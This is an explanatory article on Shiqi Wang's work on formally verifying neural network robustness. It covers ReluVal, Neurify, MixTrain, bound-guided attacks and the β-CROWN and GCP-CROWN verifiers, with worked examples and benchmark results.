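# Shiqi Wang's work on formal verification of neural network robustness

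## The verification problem and ReluVal, 2017–2018

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Testing checks only a list of individual inputs, while a proof also covers the inputs in that range that nobody has thought to try.

Shiqi Wang is a computer scientist whose doctoral work made formal verification of neural networks much faster. He earned a BEng at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2017 and a PhD at Columbia University in 2022, under Suman Jana. Wang gives his thesis title as *Efficient Neural Network Verification Using Branch and Bound*. His approach was to split a hard problem into easier cases and find a way to settle each one with little computation. The first result was ReluVal, a program he published with four Columbia colleagues in 2018.

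### What a verifier has to prove

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies max(0, z), called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The difficulty is that n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

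An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong output. Attack programs search for these inputs, usually by following the gradient of the network's output. If an attack succeeds, the network is not robust at that input. But a failed attack is little evidence of robustness, because the program has checked only some thousands of points in a practically infinite space and may have missed a violation between them.

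To rule violations out, a verifier has to prove a statement of this form:

f(x) > 0 for every x in C

C is the set of inputs to check, and f is the network plus the arithmetic needed to express the property as a condition on the sign of f's output. For an image classifier, C might contain every image that differs from a given image by at most ε, the perturbation radius, at each pixel. Then f is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and the verifier must prove f > 0 separately for each rival. For a property such as "the output never exceeds 20", f is 20 minus the output, and the condition is f ≥ 0.

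Verification can be treated as a minimisation problem, because the property holds if the smallest value of f over C is positive. Finding that minimum exactly can take hours even for small networks, according to *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), a set of lecture slides by one of Wang's later co-authors. But a positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove the property.

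A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every property, true or false, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys only sound methods but includes incomplete ones. This priority makes sense because an unsound verifier gives false assurance, while an incomplete one sometimes answers "unknown", which is only a nuisance.

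### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They then built a solver that worked tolerably well in practice, and in 2018 it was the tool that new verifiers had to outperform.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The user asks whether any input in C violates the property. If the resulting constraints have no solution, the property holds. Simplex can handle the weighted sums because they are linear, but it can't handle ReLUs. Trying every ReLU both on and off would take 2³⁰⁰ cases for a network with 300 of them. Reluplex instead gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that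 don't match the ReLU function. It repairs these mismatches as it searches, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to fix it permanently. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues this work with a Reluplex-based framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware, and were exploring replacing it with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the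 lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can show that a continuous function has no region of inputs that produces bad outputs. The properties they specify are rules a pilot would recognise, such as that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing.

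Some of the properties turned out to be false, which exposed mistakes in the specification as well as in the networks. Under one rule, "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow, but Reluplex reported violations on 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the rule too strict. Another violation was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network to fix it.

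Reluplex was slow, though. On its hardest rule, it needed about 1.5 million case splits and 394,517 seconds (four and a half days) for 41 networks, and it timed out on four more.

### Intervals in place of a solver

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) replaced the solver entirely with interval arithmetic, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier to track error in numerical computation. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3, then b − a lies between 1 and 3. In a network, the input ranges are carried through each layer to give a range for the output. This takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times, whereas a solver may need millions of rounds of algebra on a large table of equations. It also parallelises well, because separate regions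 of the input can go to separate processors.

However, the output range is usually far too wide. Wang and colleagues show why with a toy steering network. Its two inputs are the distance x to an intruder, which ranges from 4 to 6, and the angle of approach y, which ranges from 1 to 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the output is at most 20.

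Plain interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Subtracting gives a smallest output of 11 − 11 = 0 and a largest of 27 − 5 = 22, so the proof fails. But the output can never be 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent even though both depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem, and most of ReluVal is designed to reduce it.

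One solution is to represent each neuron as a formula instead of a range of numbers. The two neurons remain 2x + 3y and x + y, and subtracting the second from the first gives an output of x + 2y. Substituting the input ranges only at this point gives the exact output range, 6 to 16, so the property holds.

The other solution is to split the input range. Wang and colleagues split y at 3 and return to plain interval arithmetic. The lower half gives [2, 16] and the upper half [6, 20], so the output lies within [2, 20], which is just tight enough. Splitting helps because narrower input ranges leave less room for combining neuron values that no single input could produce.

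### How the algorithm runs

ReluVal combines the two fixes. For each neuron, it stores two linear functions of the network's inputs, a lower bound and an upper bound on the neuron's value. In the first layer, the two are identical. In later layers, multiplying by a positive weight keeps each bound in its role, while multiplying by a negative weight swaps them because it reverses the inequality.

At each ReLU, ReluVal computes the largest and smallest values that its lower and upper formulas can take over the current input box. If the ReLU's input can never be negative, ReluVal keeps both formulas unchanged. If it can never be positive, the output is zero. An unstable ReLU, whose input can have either sign, is harder to handle because no single linear formula describes it. In that case, ReluVal sets the lower formula to zero. It keeps the upper formula if that formula never goes negative in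 the box, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value, a constant that no longer depends on the network's inputs.

Suppose the second hidden neuron in the toy network instead computed x − y, which runs from −1 to 5 over the same inputs. ReluVal would replace the neuron's output with the interval [0, 5] and bound the network's output by [6, 27], when the true range is [8, 26]. One unstable ReLU loosens the bounds modestly, but in a network with many of them the errors compound from layer to layer.

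If the final bound rules out a violation, ReluVal has proved the property for that box. If not, it runs the actual network on the midpoint of the box. If the output there violates the property, ReluVal has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. The splits form a tree, and the property is proved for the original box once every branch ends in a proof.

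The choice of which input to cut matters a good deal. ReluVal makes a backward pass through the network to bound the gradient of the output with respect to each input, treating the slope of an unstable ReLU as anywhere from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each input's largest possible gradient by the width of that input's range and cuts the input with the largest product. In the toy network, the gradients are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4. The products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal cuts y first.

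ReluVal can also use these gradients to avoid splitting some input ranges. If the gradient for an input is positive throughout the box, or negative throughout, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases. Its extremes therefore lie at the two ends of the input's range, and ReluVal can replace the range with those two endpoints.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a finite number of cuts will verify any property that holds with some margin, though the number may be far beyond any real time limit. Their proof uses Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the computed output range is at most some constant L times as wide as the input range. Cutting every input range of width w into N equal pieces produces boxes whose computed ranges are each at most L·w/N wide. Each computed range contains at least one value that the network really takes, so it can extend past the true range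 by at most L·w/N on either side, and the total overestimate is at most 2L·w/N. In the toy network, halving both input ranges exactly halves the overshoot of plain intervals, from 6 to 3 at each end, and gives [3, 19].

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002 on a machine that keeps seven decimal places. Ordinary rounding turns this range into [0, 0]. If the next weight is 1,000, the range should become [0.00001, 0.00002], but it stays at [0, 0], which excludes the true value. ReluVal therefore rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen a range but never narrow it.

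Katz and colleagues had warned that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding error increased confidence in its results but did not guarantee soundness. For one of the ACAS Xu rules, Wang and colleagues left out two networks because Reluplex had reported counterexamples for them that did not exist. Rounding error also caused problems in later verifiers.

### What ReluVal could settle

The main experiment covered the 45 ACAS Xu networks and 15 properties, ten from the Reluplex work and five new ones. Some properties apply to all 45 networks and others to only one. ReluVal settled all 15. ("Proved" would be the wrong word, since several are false on some networks.) Wang and colleagues put the average speedup over Reluplex at about 200 times, but that figure hides an enormous spread:

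| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
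| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores best | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |

The first row shows the paper's main example, a property that ReluVal proved in about four hours and Reluplex had not resolved after more than five days.

It is not clear how the figure of 200 was calculated. Over all 15 properties, the median speedup is at least 107 and the plain mean is above 2,000, while Reluplex's total running time was at least 8.5 times ReluVal's. The ratio of total times is the fairest guide for someone who needs to check the whole set, because the hardest properties account for most of the running time. ReluVal also spread its work over several processor cores, which is hard to do with a solver like Reluplex, so the ratios probably reflect extra hardware as well as a better method. Even with the lowest ratio and some allowance for hardware, ReluVal was a large advance for one paper.

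The second and last rows use identical input ranges, but ReluVal took over 100,000 seconds on one and a tenth of a second on the other. The number of networks explains only a small part of the difference. A verifier that splits the input range finishes almost immediately if the property holds by a wide margin or fails at the first midpoint, but it needs a huge number of splits where the network comes close to violating the property.

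Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal with and without each component. Symbolic formulas helped most. They roughly halved the average depth of the tree of cuts, which reduced the running time by 99.99% because the tree can double in size with every level. Using gradients to choose which input to cut took up to 96% less time than cutting inputs in a fixed order. The shortcut for rising or falling outputs saved about 17%.

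They also compared ReluVal with a leading attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on 40 ACAS Xu cases that all contained a violation. The attack found violations in 6 cases when it started from 10 random inputs and in 24 when it started from 50. ReluVal found all 40, but they do not explain how they chose the cases, and if they used ReluVal to choose them, a perfect score was guaranteed. The attack's misses are more informative. An engineer who relied on the attack would have passed at least 16 faulty cases as safe.

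ReluVal can also map where a network fails. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000. The program split that range into 262,144 pieces and showed that every violation lay beyond a distance of about 6,402. A designer could use such a map to keep the network away from that region.

### Five inputs against 784

The results on images are much weaker. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs, with 98.28% test accuracy. Out of 1,000 images, ReluVal proved 956 robust at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, but whole-number radii make sense only on the usual 0–255 scale, where a change of 2 is invisible.

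The paper's introduction gives a figure of 39.4% of 5,000 images for radius 5, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The experiments section describes only 1,000 images and reports that the proportion falls quickly to zero as the radius grows. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) later tested ReluVal on three MNIST networks, one with the same layer sizes, and found that it "always times out" at radius 5 and above with a limit of 20 minutes per image. A longer limit or a differently trained network might explain the difference, but the 39.4% figure is not a safe basis for judging what ReluVal could do on images.

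The convergence proof explains the drop. N is the number of pieces each input is split into, so a network with d inputs needs Nᵈ boxes to cover the whole set. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs makes 32 boxes, and quartering them makes 1,024, which a computer can check easily. Halving each of 784 pixels makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits. Splitting the most influential pixel first helps only a little, because each pixel contributes a small share of the uncertainty and splitting one leaves the other 783 as wide as before. The team's next verifier, Neurify, splits on unstable ReLUs instead.

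## Neurify, verifiable training and stronger attacks, 2018–2020

Neurify, which Wang and colleagues published later in 2018, bounds each unstable ReLU more tightly than ReluVal does. When those bounds can't settle a property, Neurify splits on the ReLUs instead of splitting on the inputs as ReluVal does.

### Tighter bounds for unstable ReLUs

Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l = −2 to u = 2. ReluVal records only that the output lies between 0 and 2. It no longer tracks how the output depends on z, so the dependency problem returns.

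Neurify keeps the connection by bounding the output between two parallel lines:

z·u/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z − l)·u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. In the example both have a slope of ½, so the output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1.

| z | True output | ReluVal's bounds | Neurify's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 |
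| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The gap between the bounds falls from 2 to 1. The lower line allows negative outputs, which no ReLU can produce, but this drawback is usually small compared with the benefit of keeping z in the formula.

Wang and colleagues call this technique symbolic linear relaxation. A relaxation replaces a ReLU with linear bounds that contain all its possible values. In the earlier toy network, which has one unstable ReLU and outputs 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y), the true output range is [8, 26]. ReluVal computes [6, 27], while Neurify's linear bounds, with a slope of 5/6, give about [7.67, 26.17].

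Wang and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error, which is −ul/(u − l) for each line. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. At z = 0, it therefore can't pass below the line joining those two points, which is −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU there. The pair is the best choice for a single neuron in isolation, but not necessarily for bounding the network's final output. On three MNIST networks, the output ranges were about half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic.

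### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Only unstable ReLUs need a relaxation, and for most networks they are a small proportion of the total. Wang and colleagues handle them with a method they call directed constraint refinement. Neurify ranks the unstable ReLUs by the gradient of the network's output with respect to each one's input, because an error in a neuron with a large gradient affects the output most. It then splits the first neuron on the list into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears.

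The condition that defines each case is a split constraint. When ReluVal halves an input range, the result is still a box, so it can find the minimum of a linear formula simply by setting each input to one end of its range. But a split constraint such as x − y ≤ 0 cuts the box at a slant, so Neurify passes each case to a linear programming (LP) solver, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints.

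The solver looks for an input that lies in the box, satisfies the split constraints and violates the property under the relaxed bounds. If no such input exists, Neurify has proved that case. Otherwise, it runs the real network on the input the solver returns. The search ends if that input actually violates the property. If it doesn't, the relaxation was too loose, and Neurify splits the next neuron.

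With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ cases, and once all of them are split, no relaxation is left and the answer is exact. Splitting a problem into cases and bounding each one is called branch and bound. The worst case is still exponential, but it no longer depends on the number of pixels, and Neurify often finishes after splitting only a few neurons. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided at radius 5, and splitting reduced that to 12. At radius 10, splitting reduced the number only from 100 to 90.

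### What Neurify could settle

Wang and colleagues describe a test set of nine networks, five datasets and six kinds of property, but in their table they list only four datasets and count the 45 ACAS Xu networks as one. One group of networks detects Android malware from 545,334 input features. For these networks, they check that adding permissions to a malicious app never makes the network classify it as harmless.

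Across 4,198 checks with a limit of one hour each, Neurify proved 1,627 properties, found counterexamples to 1,870 and left 701 undecided, or one in six. (The paper's summary table swaps the proved and violated counts for four of the networks. These totals follow its detailed tables.)

The paper's introduction gives average speedups of 5,000 times over Reluplex and 20 times over ReluVal, but a later passage gives the 5,000 figure as a maximum. Neither description matches the results for the 15 ACAS Xu properties, where the speedup over Reluplex ranges from 8 to 148,872 times. By total running time, Neurify was at least 78 times as fast as Reluplex and about 9 times as fast as ReluVal. The hardest property took ReluVal 117,243 seconds and Neurify 16,492 seconds.

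The largest network was DAVE, a model that steers a car from camera images, with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues checked on ten images whether the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of its original value, a generous margin for a car. At a pixel radius of 1, Neurify proved the property for five and ran out of time on the other five. At radius 2 it proved it for one image, and at radius 8 it found violations for all ten.

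### Training networks to be verifiable

A network that is hard to verify may still be robust. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training images. It does not discourage weights that make relaxation errors compound into very wide bounds.

In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured the extent of this problem using verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within the chosen radius. They reported 0% verified accuracy for every network they trained in the ordinary way, and also 0% after adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples found by projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-following attack. One adversarially trained network resisted PGD on 96% of MNIST test images, but the verifier could not prove robustness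 for any of them.

Better verifiers have not removed the problem. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) allowed a modern verifier up to ten minutes per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of 500 images on an adversarially trained network and 64.4% on a network of the same design trained for verifiability. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that verifiable training produces sparser activations. This may partly explain the gap, because a ReLU that outputs zero for the whole input set needs no relaxation.

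Verifiable training uses the verifier's bounds to train the network. For each image, bound propagation carries lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer to find the worst scores that any change within the radius could produce. The loss computed from those scores, called the verified loss, is at least as high as the loss any attack within the radius could cause. Training reduces the verified loss by gradient descent. In 2018 the leading version, by Eric Wong and colleagues, was hundreds of times slower than ordinary training.

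MixTrain reduces computation by calculating the verified loss on a random sample of images, sometimes only one in each batch of 50. Wang and colleagues found that the verified losses of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same distribution as those of all 50,000 training images. Sampling does not weaken the final guarantee, because the verifier still checks each test image separately after training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, sampling more images raised verified accuracy but lengthened training. One image per batch took 15 minutes and gave 37.6% verified accuracy, while 20 images took 2 hours 42 minutes and gave 45.4%.

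The other difficulty is that verifiability conflicts with plain accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave a verifiably trained network further ordinary training, its ordinary loss fell and its verified loss rose. Reversing the order had the opposite effect. MixTrain therefore minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × verified loss

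After each pass through the training data, the method raises α by 0.05 if accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it by 0.05 otherwise. On the small CIFAR-10 network, this gave 37.6% verified accuracy, compared with 30.9% when α was fixed at 0.5. Plain accuracy hardly changed.

The results for a larger CIFAR-10 network show both the gain and the remaining cost. The radius is about 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale:

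| Training method | Training time | Plain accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 minutes | 86.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 4 h 49 min | 80.9% | 0% |
| Verifiable, Wong's method | 12 h | 61.9% | 49.4% |
| MixTrain, 1 image per batch | 3 h 59 min | 77.9% | 41.6% |
| MixTrain, 10 images per batch | 12 h | 74.1% | 50.2% |

With equal training time, MixTrain's main advantage over Wong's method is 12 points of plain accuracy. On the larger MNIST network at a radius of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), however, Wong's method had the higher verified accuracy, 96.4% against 95.2%. Wang and colleagues report that MixTrain reached a given verified accuracy 15 times faster on average. The MNIST results raise that average, because Wong's method usually failed to reach the target there within 24 hours. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, MixTrain was about three times faster.

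MixTrain also scaled to a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and reached 26.2% plain and 19.4% verified accuracy after 12 hours of training. Wong's method reached 14.4% and 5.1%. Wang lists no publication venue for the paper.

These numbers are now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 networks with 83.5% plain and 66.0% verified accuracy at radius 2/255, but only 57.2% and 35.5% at 8/255. Verifiable training still lowers accuracy considerably. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) found that their verifiable networks were less accurate than adversarially trained ones of the same design, by 9.5 points at 2/255 and 20 points at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based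 Certified Training*, report that progress at the larger radius has nearly stopped. They also show that researchers have inflated published results by habitually tuning their methods on the test set.

### Using bounds to guide an attack

Wang and his colleagues also used bound propagation to attack networks. They introduced the method in the MixTrain paper and developed it in a 2019 workshop paper.

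PGD starts from a random point within the permitted radius and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, moving the point back to the edge of the permitted region if a step leaves it. Because the gradient describes the network only at the current point, PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss even if a much higher one lies nearby. Attackers usually address this by restarting from other random points. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who developed PGD-based adversarial training, had tried 100,000 starts and found that they all ended with similar losses. They concluded that no attack using only gradients was likely to do much better.

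*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Its interval attack runs bound propagation over a small box around the current input. If the resulting bounds on an output are 2x and 2x + 3, for example, the attack uses their shared slope, 2, in place of the gradient. Because the bounds cover the whole box, their slope reflects the network's behavior across it and can lead the search past a local optimum.

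If the box is very large, the bounds are so loose that their slope may point the wrong way, and if it is very small, the slope adds little to the ordinary gradient. The attack therefore enlarges the box until the bounds can no longer rule out a violation, up to half the permitted radius. It then takes a step, repeats the process up to 20 times in the main tests, and runs PGD from the point it has reached. PGD is needed because the bounds can indicate a promising region but can't identify an actual adversarial example.

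Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three adversarially trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3, with 1,024 images. Given the same amount of time as PGD, it raised the success rate from PGD's 39.2% to 56.2% on a network with two hidden layers, and from 34.4% to 44.4% on one with five. On a convolutional network that Madry's team had released as a public challenge, the rate rose from 7.2% to 11.6%. The average relative gain over PGD is about 45%. The paper gives 47% because it compares one of the three results with a different attack.

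They repeated Madry's experiment with 100,000 random starts on two images where PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD still found no violation, while the interval attack found one from more than 50,000 of the starts. They chose these images because PGD did badly on them, so the results don't show how common such cases are. But two images are enough to show that even 100,000 failed PGD attacks don't prove robustness, and a failed interval attack doesn't prove it either.

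Stronger attacks could in principle strengthen adversarial training, but the interval attack was too slow for that. On a small MNIST network, training with it took about 15.5 hours to reach 80% accuracy under attack, 47 times as long as training with PGD. Wang and colleagues concluded that verifiable training was the more promising direction.

A verifier can prove that an image is robust, and an attack can find an adversarial example, but for some images neither succeeds. On the larger CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained with one sampled image per batch, the verifier proved 41.6% of test images robust. Another 37.8% were either misclassified without an attack or successfully attacked by the interval attack. For the remaining 20.6%, it was unknown whether an adversarial example existed. By 2026 Melis and colleagues had reduced this gap to about 3 points at a similar radius, with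 68.4% of images resisting a standard set of strong attacks and 65.1% proved robust.

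## β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and the VNN-COMP results, 2021–2026

Neurify's main bottleneck was the linear programming (LP) solver it called for every case. LP solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). *Beta-CROWN* (2021), with Wang, Huan Zhang and Kaidi Xu as joint first authors, showed how to get equally tight bounds from bound propagation alone, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once.

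### CROWN's backward pass

β-CROWN extends CROWN, a method that Zhang and others published in 2018. ReluVal and Neurify carry formulas forward from the inputs, while CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with a line beneath it if its weight is positive, or a line above it if its weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs. They are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can substitute them in and repeat the step one layer further back. It ends with a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds the true output, and the smallest value of that function over the input box is the bound.

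The upper line is the same as Neurify's. The lower line is αz, where z is the ReLU's input and the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Neurify fixes this slope at u/(u − l), which does not always give the tightest bound on the final output. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 2, Neurify's slope is ½. If the network's output is ReLU(z) + z/2, its true minimum is −1. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1, while Neurify's slope gives −2. If the output is ReLU(z) − z, the true minimum is 0. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of 0, while Neurify's slope gives −1.

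Xu, Zhang, Wang and others therefore made the slopes adjustable in a version called α-CROWN. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each slope α and changes the slopes step by step to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

### Handling split constraints without a solver

When branch and bound splits a ReLU, CROWN drops that ReLU's relaxation but still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split constraint.

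Suppose x and y each range from −1 to 1, and the backward pass has produced the lower bound x − y + 1 for a case with the split constraint x − y ≥ 0. Over the whole box, its smallest value is −1, at x = −1 and y = 1, so the proof fails. But that point violates the constraint. For inputs that satisfy it, the bound is at least 1, so the property holds in this case.

β-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the bound, where β is any number of at least 0. Since x − y is at least 0 for every input in the case, the subtraction can only lower the function there or leave it unchanged. The result is still a valid lower bound for the case, and its minimum over the whole box is easy to compute:

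| β | Bound after subtracting β(x − y) | Smallest value over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − y + 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5(x − y) + 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −(x − y) + 1 | −1 |

All four values of β are sound, but only β = 1 proves that the output is positive. Mathematicians call β a Lagrange multiplier.

In a real network, each split ReLU has its own β, and β-CROWN includes the extra term when the backward pass reaches that ReLU's layer. In cases where the ReLU's input z is negative, it adds βz instead of subtracting it. It then adjusts the αs and βs together to raise the bound, using 20 steps of gradient ascent in the experiments.

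Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal α and β give the same bound an LP solver would find for the relaxed problem with its split constraints. This follows from duality. A linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem with the same optimal value, and α and β correspond to the dual's variables. Twenty steps may not reach the optimum, but they take much less computation than solving the LP exactly.

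The equivalence assumes fixed ranges for the inputs to the hidden ReLUs. β-CROWN can also tighten those ranges as it optimises, and then its bound can be better than the LP's. Recomputing every range after each split was too slow, so in the experiments the program computed them all once at the start and then updated only the ranges of the neurons it split.

Some combinations of splits are impossible because no input satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the constraint in the example were x − y ≥ 3. No point in the box satisfies it, since x − y is at most 2. Subtracting β(x − y − 3) gives a minimum of β + 3 for every β of at least 1, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. A valid lower bound can't exceed any output the network produces in that case, so a bound that rises without limit shows that the case is empty. In practice, β-CROWN discards any case whose bound rises above 0, whether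 the case is empty or proved. Plain CROWN can't detect empty cases, so verifiers built on it still needed an LP solver to be complete.

β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks without any LP solver. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each case and only the βs remain to be optimised. The bound is then a concave function of β, which means that it has no false peaks, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to the exact minimum. In practice, the program usually finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable ReLU.

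### What β-CROWN gained

The main test used three small CIFAR-10 networks, each with 100 robustness properties and a limit of one hour per property. These are the results on the network called Base:

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, which uses an LP solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete, which uses CROWN without β | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
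| BaDNB, another GPU verifier | 309 | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

Each timeout counts as a full hour in the averages, so β-CROWN's three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. It settled the other 97 properties in about 10 seconds each, while BaBSR needed about 28 minutes for each of the 64 it settled. β-CROWN explored about 200 times as many branches as BaBSR but still finished sooner because each branch took so little time.

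Faster hardware explains only part of the gain. On a single CPU core with no GPU, β-CROWN averaged 249 seconds, more than nine times as fast as BaBSR's published result. β-CROWN also used a newer rule for choosing which ReLU to split, but with BaBSR's rule it averaged 226 seconds on the GPU. In a separate comparison with the hidden ranges held fixed, optimising only α took 234 seconds and optimising only β took 174.

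β-CROWN also made progress on networks that nobody had trained to be verifiable. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, plain CROWN proved 1% of 200 images robust and β-CROWN proved 70.5%, in 21 seconds per image on average. PGD attacks showed that the true figure could not exceed 76.5%. An earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more expensive kind of relaxation, had proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. In 2018, MixTrain's verifier had proved nothing on adversarially trained networks, and these results suggest that weak verification was partly to blame. The remaining gap was wider on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% and the upper limit was 65%.

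### Cutting planes

β-CROWN still relaxes each ReLU separately, so its bounds allow combinations of neuron outputs that no input can produce. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that excludes some of these combinations without excluding any real one.

For example, if x and y range from −1 to 1, two ReLUs with inputs x + y − 1.5 and y − x − 1.5 can never both be on, because that would require y to be at least 1.5. The largest possible sum of their outputs is 0.5, but relaxing them separately gives an upper bound of 0.75. Each ReLU can be given a switch variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, though the relaxation also allows fractions, such as 0.75 for both. Adding the constraint that the two switches sum to at most 1 lowers the upper bound to the true maximum of 0.5 without splitting.

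Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, with Zhang, Wang and Xu again joint first authors. The method extends the backward pass to handle any constraint of this kind, including ones that link neurons in different layers. Each cutting plane has its own nonnegative multiplier, as a split constraint does in β-CROWN. A split constraint is the special case in which the constraint involves only one neuron.

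The cutting planes come from CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed integer programming (MIP) problems, which are linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that general MIP solvers quickly settled some properties on which specialised verifiers timed out, sometimes without any splitting. The solvers were finding strong cutting planes but were slow at everything else. GCP-CROWN therefore uses CPLEX only to generate cutting planes and turns off its splitting. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, and the verifier adds new cutting planes as they arrive. The verifier also works on the easiest cases first, which gives CPLEX time to find stronger cutting planes for the hard ones. If CPLEX finds no cutting planes, GCP-CROWN works the same way as β-CROWN.

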